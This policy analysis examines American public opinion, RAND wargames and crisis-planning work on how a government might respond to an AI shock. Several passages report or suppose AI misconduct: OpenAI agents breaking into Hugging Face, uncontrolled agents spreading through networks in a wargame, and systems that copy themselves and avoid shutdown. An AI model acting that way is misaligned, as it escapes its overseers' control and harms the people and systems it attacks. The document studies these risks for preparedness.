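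A very large shock does show up in this series. Between early September and mid-October 2001, the share of Americans naming any economic problem fell from 39% to 20%, as people named terrorism instead. Between July and August 2026, that share rose from 28% to 38%. In the *AI 2027* scenario, one American in five names AI as the top problem after the leaked memo, about twenty times the share who named technology in September 2026.

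AI could become a more important issue to the public without a single dramatic event. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, because job losses and other disruptions will become personal. The gap between the 84% and the 27% gives his argument some support, since many people who already see a threat to workers have not yet felt it themselves. But people who lose their jobs to AI seem more likely to demand protection from it than a national effort to build it faster.

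### Racing or slowing down

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between safety and speed in AI development. Of these, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The question behind this apparent consensus for restraint did not mention a rival.

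When a question mentions a rival, the agreement weakens. Goddard reports that respondents in the Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk to humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to care about keeping a lead. Many people evidently believe AI might kill everyone but still hesitate to let another country get ahead.

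There is no consensus for racing either. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote competition with China, far fewer than wanted human control of AI. Respondents could rate both goals as important, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up. Tan's model of a two-player race includes the same conflict between the two fears, but not all voters resolve it as the model predicts.

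The parties also seem to be moving apart on AI. In 2025 Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about it. By September 2026 about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove a trend, but opinion on climate change divided in a similar way as proposals became more specific. Trump's opposition to regulation has given Republican voters a reason to see slowing AI development as a Democratic policy.

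The public has no obvious leader to follow on AI. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling it, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on the issue. In November his overall approval fell to 31% in a Verasight poll reported in *Majority of Americans Approve of Democrats' Plans for Congress* (2026). An unpopular president has many people left to win over in a crisis, but in Baum's account, rallies mainly win over people who disapprove only mildly. *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (Brenan, 2026) found that 18% of Americans were satisfied with the way things were going, which suggests there may not be many mild disapprovers.

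### A build-out that people don't want nearby

A crash AI programme would need sites for data centres. In May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

Candidates have noticed voters' concerns about AI. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report based on Politico's work, says no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Groups that supported AI regulation spent $44.4 million on the midterms, while the industry's supporters spent $27.9 million. The pro-regulation groups had the most success when they talked about jobs, children's safety and data centres rather than extinction.

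Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 38 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Washington's China tech race meets reality*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. Trump had told a rally in Ohio that if Americans turned data centres away, "They'll go to China." The votes suggest that this, his main argument, has limits, although the places that voted were not a random sample, since opponents generally have to organise before a measure reaches the ballot.

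In the November exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had mattered a great deal to their choice, compared with the 1% who mentioned them in Gallup's September survey. The gap may arise because the exit pollsters named the subject, whereas Gallup waited for people to raise it. An issue can affect many votes without being the first thing that comes to mind. In Saad's (2026) *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.

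People who oppose a data centre nearby may still support a national AI project. The government could build on military bases or in places that want the work, and companies already have considerable capacity under construction. The banker Praveen Agrawal told NDTV that this capacity should keep AI development on track through 2028, and that the greater risk was to later projects. A programme that needed many more sites would soon have to win over local residents or override them. Overriding them would be the third step on the four-step scale, and could bring together the kind of opposition that defeated Carter's Energy Mobilization Board.

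### Two Moonshots

Aschenbrenner expects agreement to form first among officials and experts, whom national polls barely cover. RAND's Day After AGI exercises have tested how such people react to an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players.

A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, whom RAND selects for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. The players need no preparation. In many sessions they play the senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They hear a briefing, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the President.

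The scenario closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. RAND ran it six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have already achieved AGI and asks the government for direct support.

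The players first wanted to know whether China could really reach AGI in a year and whether the company had really built AGI, and they wanted the government to have enough expertise to find out. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies as the technology became more powerful. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies go faster, and they identified opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

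These recommendations reach the second and third steps of the scale, but the players were divided over the race with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much being first would matter. The ones who thought it would give a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

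Predd and colleagues do not list agreement on a national crash project among their main findings. The players all heard the same briefing and faced a Chinese programme and an American breakthrough together, a stronger combination than anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. Much of their disagreement came from their existing beliefs about AGI. Six short sessions can't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast that months of alarming results will lead officials to agree, but they give some reason to doubt that one such shock would be enough to produce agreement.

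### An attack with no obvious author

Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how much the response depends on who gets the blame. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions of it in another *Infinite Potential* report. Each began with a huge cyberattack on the United States, and at first the government could not tell who was responsible. About a week later in the game, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

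Players favoured "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A president who acted too early might therefore commit the country to the wrong response. Many players also thought that if AI agents had spread that far, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for power and water, and a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly. They noted that private companies employ most of the people who can do such analysis.

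RAND has also tried a scenario with far more victims, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a global pandemic. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists.

All these exercises leave out the people whose consent a mobilization would need. They include no voters, and no member of Congress has to support a tax or explain a new power line to a district. The prepared options may also steer players towards some responses. RAND chose the players, and its funders include philanthropists worried about AI, although it says donors have no influence over its findings. Girven says the exercises' purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. They are most useful as evidence of the advice a president might hear in the first days.

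### How little a hypothetical disaster moved sceptics

An older study suggests that some well-informed people would change their minds very little even after a disaster. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI debate the question for eight weeks and look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group were specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

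At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably severe catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

The researchers also asked what probability each person would give if a particular event had happened. A series of escalating AI incidents that ended with more than 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage would have raised the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to only 0.25%. Their estimate would have risen further, to about 1%, if independent evaluators had found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

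The result is easy to overinterpret, because a sceptic could expect governments to react strongly to such a disaster and so think extinction had become hardly more likely. People might also support strict rules after 100,000 deaths without believing that everyone would die. The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

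The study is also dated, because its participants made their forecasts three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in involved some of the behaviour the concerned group had worried about, but experts still disagreed afterwards. The public seems easier to alarm than the sceptics were, judging by the 63% in the Politico poll, though "a real possibility" could mean almost any probability. A political majority for action would not need to include the most stubborn sceptics, but they could still testify against it.

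### Would ready plans decide the direction?

If people will disagree after the next shock, governments have good reason to plan some of the response in advance. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a plan to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down. They thought the plan would be needed no matter who had caused the attack, and that the United States had not done the work to write one.

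In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met at the Capitol to discuss what such preparation should include. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes their discussion. The participants favoured "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whatever happened, and were sceptical of a traditional Manhattan Project for AI. Options from the meeting included independent testing of AI systems, wargames, and a coordination centre partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Ted Lieu attended, and ten months later he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

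Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to choose such measures without predicting which crisis will come. They collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, including deliberate and accidental ones, and list actions a government might need to take in each, such as containing an AI model or cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, they then ask whether an action would apply, whether the government could carry it out in time, whether there are alternatives, how well it would work, and what harm it might cause. Under their proposal, governments should begin with the actions that help across many scenarios or protect against the worst ones.

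Plans based on the last shock may leave officials unprepared for a different one. This warning draws on earlier emergencies. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind one federal preparedness list involved terrorism.

In a trial, coordinating government agencies and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy. Containing an AI system already in use was relevant less often, but could be decisive when it was. The trial covered only 13 of the 65 actions, with at most two ratings for each, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as illustrative.

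Other plans already favor a particular response. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI Memo* (2025) criticizes the Biden administration for preferring "pilot programs" to moonshots, and a president who wanted to race could adopt its proposals. The Kill Switch Act would suit a president who wanted restraint. CNAS (2026), a think tank report, considers the choices governments would face before, during and after AGI arrives, and recommends preparing both to compete with China and to cooperate with it where possible.

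A ready plan probably affects the details and speed of a response more than its direction. NSC-68 sat unfunded for months until North Korea invaded the South, and Robot Insurgency suggests that officials would want to know who was responsible before choosing among plans. The exception is a measure that one agency can take immediately under existing law, because it may shape events before anyone has settled the larger argument.

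This could be a problem if an AI system actually escaped control. In their trial, Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments could handle parts of a cyber or biological crisis with existing institutions, but were much less ready for a loss of control. Officials might then turn first to the organisations that deal with foreign hackers, and at first treat an American accident as an attack from abroad.
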